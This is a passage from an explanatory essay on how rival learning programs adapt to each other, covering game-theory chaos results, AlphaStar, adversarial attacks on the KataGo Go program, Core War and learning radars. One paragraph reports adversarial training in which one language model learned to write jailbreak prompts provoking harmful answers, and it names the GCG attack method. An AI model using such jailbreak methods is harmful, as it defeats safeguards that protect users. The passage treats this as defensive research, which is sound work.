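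| 9 | 61.6% | 50.1% |
| 13 | 59.0% | 41.2% |
| 17 | 50.3% | 36.6% |
| 25 | 34.5% | 49.2% |
| 33 | 48.5% | 67.7% |

In round 1 the hider favours A, so A's lead for the searcher grows by 0.4 and the searcher moves to 52 per cent on A. The hider has no reason to move yet. By round 5 the searcher is following the hider to A, and the hider has begun to leave. By round 17 the hider strongly prefers B, and the searcher has only just returned to an even split. The pair completes a full cycle after about 33 rounds, but the hider is now almost 18 points from equilibrium, up from 10 at the start.

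The circle widens because each side responds to where the other was last round, and so always overshoots a little. To see how fast, let u be the logarithm of the searcher's odds on A, and v the same for the hider. Both are zero at equilibrium. Close to it, the rule becomes

- new u = u + εv
- new v = v − εu

Squaring and adding gives (new u)² + (new v)² = (1 + ε²)(u² + v²), so the distance from equilibrium grows by a factor of √(1 + ε²) every round. The gap between two runs that start close together obeys the same equations, so it grows at the same rate. Both double about every 139 rounds at ε = 0.1 and about every 35 rounds at ε = 0.2.

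### Chaos in accumulated payoffs

Cheung and Piliouras (2019), in *Vortices Instead of Equilibria in MinMax Optimization*, proved a much more general version of this. They followed a small cloud of possible starting points, rather than a single run, and measured its volume in the space of running payoff totals, where the calculation is simpler than in the space of probabilities. In every zero-sum game except trivial ones, in which each side has an option that is best whatever the other does, the cloud's volume grows by a factor of about 1 + Cε² per round, where C is positive and depends on the game and the current position. At the equilibrium of the two-band game, C is exactly 1, which matches the worked example because the cloud stretches by √(1 + ε²) in each of two directions.

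A cloud whose volume grows exponentially must become exponentially wide, so some points that began close together end up far apart. Cheung and Piliouras measure how fast points separate by the Lyapunov time, which is roughly how long two starting points stay within twice their original distance. They show that this time is at most of order 1/ε², where ε is the step size, so doubling the step size cuts it to about a quarter, as in the drop from 139 rounds to 35. The same conclusion holds for a wider family of learning rules, for two sides that use different rules from this family, and for step sizes that shrink slowly over time.

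Cheung and Piliouras take this to mean that nobody can predict day-to-day behaviour in such games, but the two-band game doesn't support so strong a conclusion. When a quantity doubles every round, nearby starting points also separate exponentially, yet anyone who knows the starting value to within 1 per cent can predict every later value to within 1 per cent. The two-band spiral behaves much like this near equilibrium, because the gap between two runs and their distance from equilibrium grow together.

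Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2022) point out in *Unpredictable Dynamics in Congestion Games* that the results for zero-sum games do not establish chaos under the stricter Li–Yorke definition, which requires a very large set of starting points whose paths repeatedly come together and separate again. They proved this kind of chaos for congestion games, in which a crowd chooses between two roads and each road slows down as it fills. The drivers share an interest in spreading out, so the proof has little bearing on enemies.

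The proof for zero-sum games also has limits. It guarantees growth only while every option's probability stays above some floor. In the two-band game the expansion per round is 16x(1 − x)y(1 − y)ε², which falls to about an eighth of its original rate once both sides use one band 90 per cent of the time. The general theorem also requires a step size ε of no more than about 1/500 when each side has two options, and less when there are more. At 1/500, a gap near equilibrium would take more than 360,000 rounds to double. Chaos may well occur at larger steps. Cheung and Piliouras did a separate calculation without this limit for games with two options a side, but for larger games the theorem covers only learners that take very small steps.

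Cheung and Piliouras (2020) showed in *Chaos, Extremism and Optimism* that, from starting points arbitrarily close to equilibrium, multiplicative weights can lead play to the edge, where each side commits almost entirely to one option. No such pair of choices is stable in the two-band game, because one side always loses, so play eventually moves away and later gets stuck near another pair.

A searcher that gets stuck is slow to recover. At ε = 0.1, the logarithm of a side's odds can shift by at most 0.2 a round, so a searcher that has driven band B's probability down to one in a million needs about 55 rounds of losses before it listens to B even 5 per cent of the time. It would do very well while the hider stayed on one band, then fail for dozens of rounds after the hider moved. The searcher is brittle in this way because its probabilities still reflect its earlier successes.

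### Average play and the next move

For decades researchers reported that learning rules of this kind converge to equilibrium in zero-sum games, which is true of the players' average strategies. The two-band game shows why. After T rounds, A's lead for the searcher equals four times the sum of (y − ½) over those rounds, so the hider's average use of A is ½ plus the lead divided by 4T. That average approaches ½ as long as the lead grows more slowly than T, even if the lead swings back and forth.

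Over the first 32 rounds of the run above, the searcher averaged 48.7 per cent on band A and the hider 49.8 per cent, although each ranged over more than 25 percentage points.

Multiplicative weights guarantees that a player does almost as well over time as the best single option would have done, whatever the opponent does. When both sides of a zero-sum game have this guarantee, their average strategies are close to equilibrium. A fixed step size leaves a small error, which shrinking steps can remove. Cheung and Tao (2020) write in *Chaos of Learning Beyond Zero-sum and Coordination via Game Decompositions* that such theory holds even against a hostile opponent but gives little insight into day-to-day behaviour.

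A logistics officer who wants to know what share of messages will get through this month needs the average, and the mathematics supports a fairly confident answer. The average is of little help to a commander who worries about what two automated patrols might do in the next ten seconds, because both sides can take extreme positions for long stretches even when the average is near one half.

Settling at equilibrium would not make the next move predictable either, because the hider would then pick a band by what amounts to a coin toss. Even a spy who had stolen the hider's software could only guess. Cycling play is easier to forecast from one moment to the next if the forecaster knows the rule and the current position. In round 33 of the example, a searcher who knew the hider's odds could gain about 0.35 on average by listening only to band A. A learner that cycles is therefore exploitable,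 and the danger for its owner may be that the enemy can predict it too well.

### Larger games and hidden payoffs

The two-band spiral depends on play happening in rounds. If both sides adjusted continuously, the overshoot would vanish and play would circle equilibrium at a constant distance. More options can produce chaos even without the overshoot. In 2002 Yuzuru Sato, Eizo Akiyama and J. Doyne Farmer studied two learners who play rock-paper-scissors and adjust continuously. According to Cheung and Piliouras, the 2002 simulations found chaos in some zero-sum versions of the game. Chaos is impossible with two options a side, because the state then has only two independent numbers and a continuous path in a plane cannot cross itself. Three options a side give the state four independent numbers, which leaves room for the path to fold and tangle.

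Rock-paper-scissors is a very orderly game, so in 2013 Tobias Galla and Farmer studied games with random payoffs. They gave two players many options each and varied how much the players' interests conflicted. Their simulations suggested that learning is often chaotic when one player's gains tend to be the other's losses. These games are closer to military conditions than matching pennies is, since real opponents have many options and their interests rarely conflict completely. But the simulations show how common chaos is among randomly generated games, and the result may not hold for games shaped by radio physics or geography.

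Cheung and Tao proved a compatible result. They split any two-player game into a zero-sum part and a part in which both players want the same thing. If the zero-sum part dominates by a large enough margin, multiplicative weights expands a set of starting points almost everywhere. Such games make up a non-negligible share of all two-player games, and the chaos does not disappear when a payoff changes slightly.

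They also discuss a practical consequence for anyone who simulates such contests. Computers round off numbers at every step, in ways that depend on the processor and the software, and in a chaotic system these errors grow. Two staffs that ran the same simulation on different machines could therefore get different outcomes without either making a mistake.

Researchers have also studied whether any learning rule could always find an equilibrium. The best-known answer, which Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell published in 2003, concerns uncoupled rules, under which a player adjusts without using the other players' payoffs. *Convergence and Connectivity* (Leonte, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) reports that Hart and Mas-Colell showed that no uncoupled rule can converge to a Nash equilibrium in every game, and that later work extended this result to approximate equilibria for a wide class of rules.

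The assumption that players don't know each other's payoffs fits war well, since a government may know what a strait is worth to it but have only a rough idea of what it is worth to a rival. However, the theorem only rules out a learning rule that reaches equilibrium in every game, so a rule that fails in some games may still work in a particular one. Purely zero-sum games are a partial exception, because a player who knows its own payoffs also knows its opponent's. Most wars aren't zero-sum, because both sides usually lose from accidental escalation, by amounts that each keeps private. Play that doesn't reach equilibrium can still be predictable, for example when it follows a steady cycle.

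An intelligence service that knows how a rival ranks its options could still misjudge where a conflict is heading, at least when a third party is involved. In *What Preferences Can—and Cannot—Predict in Multi-Agent Online Learning*, Abbadi, Laraki and Mertikopoulos (2026) asked whether an observer who knows only which moves each player prefers, and not by how much, can predict where learning will end up. Sometimes this is possible. But they constructed a three-player game with a group of outcomes that, judging by preferences alone, no player has a reason to leave, and found that learners who start very close to it can still drift away.

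### Rules that settle

A small change to multiplicative weights makes play spiral toward equilibrium instead of away from it. The optimistic version adds twice the latest payoff to each total and subtracts the payoff before that. In effect, each side assumes that the latest change in payoffs will continue and responds to where the other is heading. Near equilibrium in the two-band game, this halves the distance to equilibrium about every 137 rounds at ε = 0.1 and every 33 at ε = 0.2, while the ordinary rule doubles it over almost the same periods.

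In 2020, Cheung and Piliouras used their volume method to examine the optimistic rule, which researchers had already proved converges in zero-sum games. They confirmed that the rule shrinks the cloud of starting points in those games. But they also found that in coordination games, where both players want the same outcome, the optimistic rule expands the cloud while the ordinary rule shrinks it.

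This matters for two rival patrols that both want to avoid a collision while each tries to track the other. Their interaction mixes conflict and coordination, and the balance can change within minutes. A designer who chose the optimistic rule because it is stable in conflict might make the patrols less stable when they need to cooperate.

Forgetting also stabilises play, because old successes no longer carry the learner past the point where it should turn back. If each side in the two-band game discards 1 per cent of its running totals every round, the doubling every 139 rounds at ε = 0.1 becomes a halving every 139 rounds. The threshold between growth and decay is a discard rate of about half of 1 per cent.

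In their road-choice model, Bielawski and colleagues found that forgetting can replace chaos with a simple alternation, in which the crowd favours one road on one day and the other on the next. This alternation is not an equilibrium, but it is easy to predict. They also found that a strong enough reaction to recent experience destabilises the system however much it forgets. In war, forgetting also carries a risk that the model leaves out, because an enemy can reuse an old trick once the other side has stopped preparing for it.

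A related method keeps learners exploring, so they never entirely give up on options that look bad. Leonte and colleagues studied Q-learning, a standard technique in which a program keeps an estimate of each option's value and usually picks the better ones. In their model, many learners are connected in a network, and each plays against its neighbours. If every pair plays a zero-sum game, any positive amount of exploration makes a continuous version of Q-learning converge to a single point, whatever the shape of the network.

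That point is a quantal response equilibrium, in which players favour better options but sometimes choose worse ones. In the symmetric two-band game, it is the even split. In most games it differs from the Nash equilibrium, and the gap grows with exploration, so gaining stability means losing some performance.

Their result for games that are not zero-sum depends on how densely the learners are connected. In experiments where each learner interacted with only a few others, 200 learners converged with little exploration. In earlier simulations by James Sanders and colleagues, where each learner's payoff depended on all the others, as few as five learners failed to converge. This suggests that a drone swarm whose members each respond to a few neighbours would be easier to keep stable than one whose members respond to all the others. However, the proofs assume that every connected pair plays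 the same game, and a military designer can limit the connections on only one side of a war.

Regularized methods add a penalty for straying from a reference strategy, so play settles at a compromise between the reference and the true equilibrium. The designer then moves the reference towards the point where play settled and repeats the process. Over many repetitions, play can approach the true equilibrium if the designer chooses well how strong to make the penalty and when to move the reference.

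### Noise, and what it does to convergence

Most of these results assume that learners see accurate payoffs, but a searcher in the field sees only a single hit or miss. Suppose it learns after each round which band the hider used and updates on that alone. At ε = 0.1, each round then shifts the logarithm of its odds up or down by 0.2. After 25 rounds, chance alone will typically have moved the searcher from an even split to roughly 73 to 27. Over the same 25 rounds, the sensitivity behind the chaos theorem enlarges a small gap by only about 13 per cent. In this example, a forecaster would lose track of play because of random outcomes long before chaos mattered.

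Lotidis, Mertikopoulos and colleagues (2025) showed in *Multi-Agent Learning Under Uncertainty* that the long-run effect of persistent noise depends on the type of game. In games such as matching pennies, which they call null-monotone, nothing pulls the players back towards equilibrium. Without noise, continuous-time play circles the equilibrium forever at a fixed distance. With noise, play drifts outwards. It sometimes wanders back, but the average time it takes to get closer to equilibrium than it started is infinite. Because probabilities must stay between zero and one, the drift in the two-band game leads towards the edges, where each side commits almost entirely to one band.

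In the other type, which they call strongly monotone, each player's returns fall off as it moves further in one direction, which pulls play back towards equilibrium. Something similar might happen with radio bands if a side that crowds all its radios onto one band suffers interference from its own transmissions. Noise still prevents play from settling exactly, but play repeatedly returns to the neighbourhood of equilibrium, and spends most of its time there when the equilibrium is a genuine mix. Lotidis and colleagues calculate a radius from the amount of noise and the strength of the pull, and show that in the long run play is within twice this radius of equilibrium at least three quarters of the time.

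This second result is about as useful to a forecaster as the theory gets. It gives a range and the share of time play will spend inside it, without requiring the exact starting point. Whether it applies to a given military contest depends on whether over-concentration harms both sides more as it increases, which engineers could in principle measure.

Zhang and Stella (2026), in *Teaching an Old Dynamics New Tricks*, present a learning rule that works despite noise, even in ordinary zero-sum games. It is based on early work in game theory by George Brown, John von Neumann and John Nash. At each step, a player compares each option's payoff with the player's current average payoff. The player then shifts probability towards the options that beat the average, taking it from all options in proportion to their current probabilities. If no option beats the average, the probabilities stay the same.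 Zhang and Stella prove that when payoffs are noisy, play settles close enough to equilibrium that the amount of noise limits how much a player could still gain by switching.

This result differs from that of Lotidis and colleagues, who found that noise drives play away from equilibrium in the same kind of game, because the learners are different. Lotidis and colleagues' learners add up payoffs over the whole past and keep reacting to new ones with the same strength. Zhang and Stella's use only current payoffs and take smaller and smaller steps, so the noise gradually averages out.

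Zhang and Stella also explain why the other stabilising methods can struggle. Optimistic methods treat the difference between the last two payoffs as a trend, but when payoffs are noisy, much of that difference is random. Regularized methods have trouble when payoffs change, because the reference strategy and the true equilibrium both move. In one test, where the payoffs of rock-paper-scissors changed continuously, the regularized rule swung widely around the equilibrium, while Zhang and Stella's rule stayed close to it. However, their proof assumes a fixed game, and its shrinking steps would eventually make a learner too slow to adapt to a new one.

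### Where war departs from the models

All of these theorems require a fixed game, but war keeps changing the payoffs. For example, a new receiver may let the searcher detect a message on band A twice as often, which moves the equilibrium and makes the learner's data obsolete.

Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, observes that engineers often treat the opponent as part of a fixed environment so that they can use methods built for a single learner. This is correct when the opponent's strategy is frozen, but not when both sides are learning. For example, a jammer trained against recordings of an enemy radar has learned to beat the recordings, and equipment tests are needed to find out whether it can beat a radar that responds to it.

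The models also assume that each side has a complete list of options from the start. Multiplicative weights can shift probability between band A and band B, but it cannot add band C, and it does not account for a hider who gives up radio and sends a courier. Much wartime adaptation consists of adding options to the list. Convergence theorems cannot rule out such surprises, and chaos theorems do not describe them, since the surprises come from an engineer's idea rather than from tiny differences in the starting point.

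The theory's relevance also depends on how long a round lasts. If a round is a ten-millisecond radio exchange, 139 rounds take 1.4 seconds, so the process the theory describes could happen within one engagement. With monthly software updates, 139 rounds take more than eleven years, and even at ε = 0.2 a small difference would need almost three years to double. Organisations may react more sharply than this, and at ε = 1 the near-equilibrium formula gives a doubling every two rounds. But ε has no obvious counterpart in a procurement office, and most wars contain too few monthly updates for long-run averages to mean much. The mathematics is therefore most relevant to automatic exchanges between machines, where rounds are short and engineers have fixed the options in advance.

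Finally, both sides of the mathematical debate assume that learners can see how well they did, at least on average. The noise in Lotidis and colleagues' models, and in those of Zhang and Stella, is as likely to overstate an option's payoff as to understate it, so it cancels out over many rounds. An enemy's deception need not cancel out, because it can consistently favour one option. If a hider broadcasts fake messages on band B while sending the real ones on band A, the searcher records successes on B, and listening for longer adds more of them. The searcher may then settle steadily on the wrong band.

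## Experiments with programs trained against each other

Researchers have let programs learn against each other in games far too large for exact proofs. They can watch whether play settles and also measure exploitability, which is how much an opponent trained specifically against a strategy can gain from it. They freeze one program, train a second against it, and count the second program's wins. This count gives a lower bound on exploitability, because a stronger opponent might win more often.

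### AlphaStar's league

StarCraft II is a video game in which two players build bases and armies and fight while seeing only part of the map. A match lasts about ten minutes. Each type of unit beats some types and loses to others, somewhat as in rock-paper-scissors. In 2019 DeepMind's program AlphaStar ranked above 99.8 per cent of rated human players (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*).

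Programs that master board games often train against copies of themselves, a method called self-play. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), a summary for general readers, uses rock-paper-scissors to explain why self-play was not enough for StarCraft. A program that favours rock learns to switch to paper, later to scissors, and eventually back to rock, forgetting along the way how to beat its earlier versions.

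Vinyals and colleagues measured the forgetting in a smaller test with one map and one type of army. Plain self-play produced a program with a chess-style rating of 1,519, but it won only 46 per cent of games on average against the past version that beat it most often. Training against an even mixture of all past versions gave a rating of 1,143. The best method split the games between self-play and past versions, and chose a past version more often the more it beat the current program. This gave a rating of 1,540 and raised the average win rate against the most difficult past version to 71 per cent. A developer who compared only the ratings of the self-play program and the best program would have missed the forgetting.

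The full league had twelve learners, all trained over the same 44 days. Three main agents, one for each of the game's three types of army, trained to beat every opponent. Three main exploiters played only against the current main agents and trained to exploit their flaws. Six league exploiters trained to exploit flaws that the whole league shared. Each learner periodically added a frozen copy of itself to the pool of opponents, which grew to almost 900. The researchers periodically reset the exploiters to a program that imitated human players, so that they would develop new strategies. In the smaller test, adding both kinds of exploiter raised the main agents' rating from 1,540 to 1,824.

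The league did not cycle much. Newer agents mostly beat older ones, and the main exploiters had less success as training went on. In this case mutual adaptation made the programs more robust, but only because the designers included opponents trained to find faults. *TStarBot-X* (2020) describes an independent attempt to rebuild the league with less computing power. Fully training the exploiters took more than ten days per period. With shorter training they could hardly keep up with the main agent, which limited what it could learn from them, and the problem grew as training continued.

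Nobody knows how exploitable the final version of AlphaStar was. It played under anonymous accounts, so human opponents could not study it over many games, and Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that their tests did not measure how well opponents could exploit it through repeated play. Grzegorz Komincz, a professional player, said he could still spot weaknesses.

### A blind spot in Go

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. Go had looked safer than StarCraft because both players see the whole board and programs that learned by self-play were far better than any human. The researchers trained an attacking program against a fixed version of KataGo. The attacker could run KataGo's neural network on any position and read the output, but it had no access to the network's weights.

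The first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. The attacker won 99.9 per cent of games when KataGo played without looking ahead. After the researchers added a rule against early passing, the same attacker lost all 1,000 games. They trained again and found a deeper weakness.

The second attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures it. KataGo seems unable to detect that a ring-shaped group is in danger. It typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The attacker won all 1,048 games against a KataGo that did not look ahead. It won 97.3 per cent of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions a move, which makes KataGo much stronger than any human player. When KataGo searched 10 million positions a move, the attacker won 72 per cent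 of 50 games. Training the attacker took about 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo.

The program trained to attack KataGo plays Go badly and loses to human amateurs. KataGo is a clear case of brittleness because it was strong against ordinary opponents but failed suddenly against an unusual one. Self-play probably did not expose the weakness because both players had it. A copy of KataGo does not attack rings of stones, so KataGo never had to learn to defend them.

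The attack also worked against programs it had not been trained against, but much less often, winning 6.1 per cent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the attack by studying the game records and then beat a top KataGo bot online in more than 90 per cent of games without computer help.

### Three attempts to fix it

KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded within weeks. From December 2022, he started 0.08 per cent of the program's training games from positions where a ring attack was under way. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against the new version. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won 47 per cent of 400 games at 4,096 positions a move. In February 2024, Wu added positions from two newer attacks, but researchers also beat the May 2024 version.

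This exchange resembles wartime adaptation more closely than most laboratory experiments do, because people on both sides studied failures, chose new training data and released updates over months. The defender improved each time but could still be beaten.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested Wu's method and two others. One was an arms race of nine rounds. In each round, the defender trained against a frozen attacker until the defender stopped improving, and then the attacker trained against the frozen defender. The other replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, which processes the board differently, in case the old design had caused the blind spot. The researchers then tested each defended program against attackers trained specifically to beat it.

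| Defence | Attack | Positions searched per move by the defender | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu's method, December 2023 version | New trick without a ring | 512 | 91% |
| Wu's method, December 2023 version | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Wu's method, May 2024 version | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine-round arms race | Ring, attacker trained afresh | 512 | 81% |
| Nine-round arms race | Ring, attacker trained afresh | 4,096 | 4% |
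| Nine-round arms race | Ring, last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The last defender in the arms race could beat all the earlier attackers in the series, but a newly trained attacker exposed a weakness that they had not. Training that attacker took less than 5 per cent of the computing power used to train the defender. When the defender searched 4,096 positions a move, the new attacker won only 4 per cent of games, whereas the original attacker had won 97 per cent against the unprotected KataGo at the same level. This suggests that the nine rounds of training made attacks harder.

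Nearly all the successful attacks were variations on the ring. A person would find these variations minor and no harder to defend against, but the defenders seem to have learned particular rings rather than the general idea. Over the nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing power as training the defenders, so countering a known attack took relatively little computing. But an attacker could win by finding a single ring that the defender misjudged, so the defender had to be able to counter all of them.

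Later work has found similar patterns outside Go. *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an attack on a program that corrects errors in quantum computers. Retraining the program cut the original attacker's success rate from 91.2 to 16.2 per cent, but a new attacker found a different weak point.

Joint training can still make a model much more resistant to attack. In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025), one language model learned to write prompts that provoke harmful answers while another learned to resist them. The researchers then tried other attack methods on the defender. With one that writes readable prompts, the kind the defender had practised against, the success rate fell from 45.0 per cent against the original model to 7.2 per cent. It fell proportionally less, from 61.6 to 25.3 per cent,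 with GCG, a method outside the main focus of the defence.

Training a new attacker for every test takes a lot of computation. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) presents MADRID, a method that needs less computation because it searches for game situations a program handles badly instead of training an attacker. Such tools could make new tests more routine, but they would be just as useful to an enemy with a copy of the program.

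### Digital Red Queen

Core War, a programming game from 1984, puts short programs called warriors into the memory of a simulated computer, where each tries to make the others crash. Some warriors scatter fatal instructions through the memory, others copy themselves, and others search for an opponent before attacking. A warrior can overwrite its own code as well as its opponents'.

Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Red Queen*, used a small OpenAI language model, GPT-4.1 mini, to write warriors. The name comes from the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who has to keep running to stay in the same place. Each run began with a single warrior, and each round worked as follows:

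1. The language model rewrites existing warriors in ways that might improve them.
2. A simulator makes each new warrior fight the champions of earlier rounds, and rewards it for surviving and for outlasting them.
3. An archive sorts warriors by how many processes they start and how much memory they reach, and keeps the best of each kind. This gives odd but promising designs time to improve.
4. The best warrior becomes the new champion. It never changes again, and later warriors have to beat it.

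The newest warrior learns against opponents that all stay fixed. The researchers did 96 independent runs from different starting warriors. The full runs produced 1,920 archives, which implies 20 rounds per run.

For comparison, the researchers first evolved warriors for a single round against one opponent, repeating this for each of 294 human-written warriors. For 96.3 per cent of the human-written warriors, at least one of the resulting specialists could win or tie. But the average specialist could beat or tie with only 27.9 per cent of them, so training against one fixed enemy had produced brittle programs.

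Over many rounds the warriors became more general, meaning that each could beat or tie with a larger share of a test set of 317 human-written warriors. The researchers highlighted one unusually strong warrior that beat or tied with 84.5 per cent. Generality rose even in runs where each new warrior fought only the previous champion. Those runs still had a kind of memory, because each round's search started with the code of all earlier champions.

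Warriors from different runs also became more alike in behaviour, tending to do well and badly against the same human opponents, but their code did not converge. The behavioural convergence was weak and appeared only when the researchers combined many runs. According to the curve they fitted, full convergence would take an exponential number of rounds. Change within each run also slowed, but this was partly an effect of the setup, since each new champion makes less difference as the list of opponents grows.

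Warriors trained against up to ten past champions formed 77 per cent fewer cycles than warriors trained against only the latest champion. A cycle here is a group of three warriors in which the first beats the second, the second beats the third and the third beats the first.

In Core War, a small change to a warrior's code can reverse the result of a battle. Yet a simple statistical model based only on the code explained about 46 per cent of the variation in how general the warriors were. A forecaster might therefore be able to estimate roughly how well a program will do against many opponents, but not predict which program will win a particular battle.

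The human-written warriors are a useful test of generality, but nobody designed them to beat the evolved ones. KataGo also did extremely well against people before anyone trained an attacker against it. Kumar and colleagues did not report a comparable attack on their final champions, so the rise in generality does not show that the champions were hard to exploit.

### An eavesdropper and a detector

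Another pair of learners made no such progress in Bagunu's (2026) *No Convergence in Learned Eavesdropping–Detection Dynamics for BB84 Quantum Key Distribution*, which simulated a way for two people to create a secret key from quantum signals. An eavesdropper who measures a signal can disturb it, so the two people check their error rate and usually stop if it reaches about 11 per cent. Intercepting every signal causes errors in about 25 per cent of the bits the two people keep, but intercepting a fifth of them adds only about 5 percentage points. On a line with 1 per cent natural errors, the total is about 6 per cent, so the eavesdropping will often go unnoticed.

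In the simulation, the eavesdropper learned when to intercept, and the detector learned where to set its alarm threshold, between 8 and 12 per cent. The detector lost points for false alarms. The two sides took turns training, each for 10,000 simulated sessions against a frozen opponent. Bagunu tried three learning rules and three levels of natural error, with five runs of each combination. Most runs lasted five rounds, but Bagunu extended five of the nine combinations to 20.

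At the end, a new eavesdropper trained against the final detector to measure directly how exploitable it was. The detector caught this eavesdropper only 15.3 per cent of the time with 1 per cent natural errors on the line, 52.1 per cent with 3 per cent errors, and 92.5 per cent with 5 per cent errors. An ordinary fixed alarm does about as well at the 5 per cent error rate, so the last figure shows little benefit from learning.

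None of the 15 five-round runs with 3 per cent natural errors settled. In the longer runs at that error rate, the detection rate typically varied by about 24 percentage points, and it varied as much in the last ten rounds as in the first ten. With 1 per cent natural errors, ten of the 15 runs settled, judged by a rough test, usually with the eavesdropper ahead.

A further check casts doubt on the idea that the swings came from each side endlessly adapting to the other. Bagunu froze a detector and trained five eavesdroppers against it that differed only in their random starting points. Their detection rates varied by 8 to 39 percentage points, depending on the combination, about as much as the rates varied from round to round. Detectors retrained against a frozen eavesdropper varied in a similar way. Much of the movement would therefore have appeared even if the opponent had stopped adapting.

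The check also casts doubt on the measure of exploitability. The detector did not catch all five eavesdroppers about equally often, as it should have if each had found the best reply to it. Some of them probably learned poorly, and if so, that is part of why the contest failed to settle. At 3 per cent natural errors, a good round for the detector tended to precede a worse one, which is some sign that the two sides were adapting to each other. Bagunu suggests that whichever side adapts last has a temporary advantage, but calls this only a possible explanation.

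Even so, the study gives buyers of adaptive defences reason for caution, because a detector that performs well against the latest attacker may do much worse against the next one, or against the same attacker retrained from a different starting point.

### Why the results differ

The best-supported explanation for why some contests cycle less than others is that their learners train against more past opponents. The smaller AlphaStar test and Digital Red Queen both changed how many past opponents a learner faced in training while keeping most other things the same. Facing more of them reduced forgetting in the AlphaStar test and cycling in Digital Red Queen. Bagunu's learners trained only against the latest opponent, which may be why they made no lasting progress. But they were also much simpler programs, and nobody has rerun that contest with earlier opponents included.

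Training against old attacks does not protect a program against a new kind. The defender in the nine-round Go contest was still training on data from all the earlier rounds when a new attacker beat it, because that training had never exposed the weakness the attacker used. Self-play rarely exposes a weakness that both copies share, which is why the AlphaStar team added exploiter agents. A military that trained its target recognition only against camouflage designed by its own software would run a similar risk. It would do better to have a separate team search the finished system for new weaknesses, and to repeat the search after every update.

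An attack is also more likely to succeed if the attacker can practise against the target. The Go attackers could practise against a frozen copy of KataGo for as long as their budget allowed. Against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, which it had not practised against, the attack program won only a few games in a hundred. In war, a captured drone or stolen model weights could provide such access. Secrecy therefore offers some protection, but the Go expert's success suggests that this protection may not last once people understand the principle behind an attack.

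Freezing the defender also gives the attacker time to learn. In the nine-round contest, the newly trained attacker needed about 500 days of computing on one graphics processor to win more than 60 per cent of games against a defender that searched 256 positions a move. If the work divides well, 500 processors could do it in about a day. Monthly updates to the defender would then be too slow to disrupt the attack, but hourly updates might. Tseng and colleagues suggest defences that update while an attacker is still learning, but did not test any.

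### What the games leave out

An attacker in these experiments can lose thousands of games and use up only computing time. In war, each failed attempt may destroy a drone or kill a crew, and may show the enemy what the attacker is trying to do. Real opponents therefore explore less. They may also save a good trick for an important day, which would not have benefited any program in these experiments.

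The result of each game is also known for certain. KataGo's estimate of its position was wrong until the last moment, but its developer could replay every lost game and see exactly where the program went wrong. An air-defence unit that misses a drone may never learn whether the cause was jamming, a decoy or a broken cable, and so may not know which examples to add to its training data.

People also supplied much of the variety in strategies. AlphaStar began by imitating human games, and DeepMind thought it would have had almost no chance of finding successful strategies without this prior knowledge. The language model in Digital Red Queen received a manual for Core War's programming language and some example programs. There may be no comparable record of good tactics for a war between new kinds of machines.

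Escalation is the most important omission from these experiments for anyone worried about a flash war. A Go program can't respond to losing a group by attacking on a second board, and a StarCraft player doesn't risk starting a larger war by beating an opponent too badly. The experiments can therefore test whether contests between learning programs are hard to forecast and whether they produce brittle programs, but not whether the programs would escalate.

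## Tests of learning radars, jammers and target recognition

A radar and a jammer can respond to each other thousands of times a second, so learning programs controlling them could adapt to each other without an engineer's involvement. Researchers have simulated many contests between radars and jammers, but in most of them only one side learns. Image recognition research has a similar gap, because a typical test tries camouflage or decoys against a finished model without further rounds of adaptation.

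### How a radar or jammer learns

A radar sends a short radio pulse and times the echo to measure the target's distance, with each microsecond of delay adding 150 metres. A jammer can hide the echo in noise, or it can record the pulse and send back altered copies, which the radar may take for aircraft that do not exist. *Advances in Anti-Deception Jamming Strategies for Radar Systems* (Calatrava, Tang and Closas, 2025) traces how this contest developed. In the 1970s engineers built radars that keep their pulses precisely in step, which older jammers could not imitate. In the 1990s jammers gained digital memories that replay a pulse almost perfectly. Each side's advances have driven the other's, although the basic techniques have changed little.

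A learning radar automates part of this exchange:

1. It listens across its band and records which frequencies are busy.
2. It chooses the frequency, bandwidth, waveform or power of its next pulse.
3. It sends the pulse and turns the result into a reward, a single number.
4. It adjusts its policy, the rule that turns what it senses into a choice.

*Multi-Agent Spectrum Sharing* (Elliott, Metcalf and Habibi, 2026) specifies such a loop in full, for radars that share a band without a jammer. Each radar divides 100 megahertz into 1,024 slices and detects which are in use. It sends a pulse of about 10 microseconds every 205 microseconds and chooses a centre frequency and bandwidth each time, which makes nearly 4,900 choices a second. The reward rises with the bandwidth the radar uses without overlapping another transmitter, and falls when it does overlap or when it changes frequency or bandwidth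 between pulses. Such radars measure speed by comparing successive pulses, and the measurement suffers if the pulses differ too much. Changing frequency to avoid a jammer can therefore make the speed measurement worse, even when the radar avoids the jamming.

The reward that designers set determines how much risk a learning radar takes. The radar in *A Unified Anti-Jamming Design in Complex Environments Based on Cross-Modal Fusion* (2025) receives a reward of 30 when it is free of interference and −100 in one jamming case. If those were the only two outcomes, a risky frequency would have to be clear about 77 per cent of the time for the average reward to reach zero.

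A radar can choose frequencies much faster than it learns how to choose them. Once training ends, its policy stays fixed, but it can still pick a new frequency for every pulse. Elliott and colleagues trained their radars on 80 per cent of each set of recorded radio traffic and tested them on the rest.

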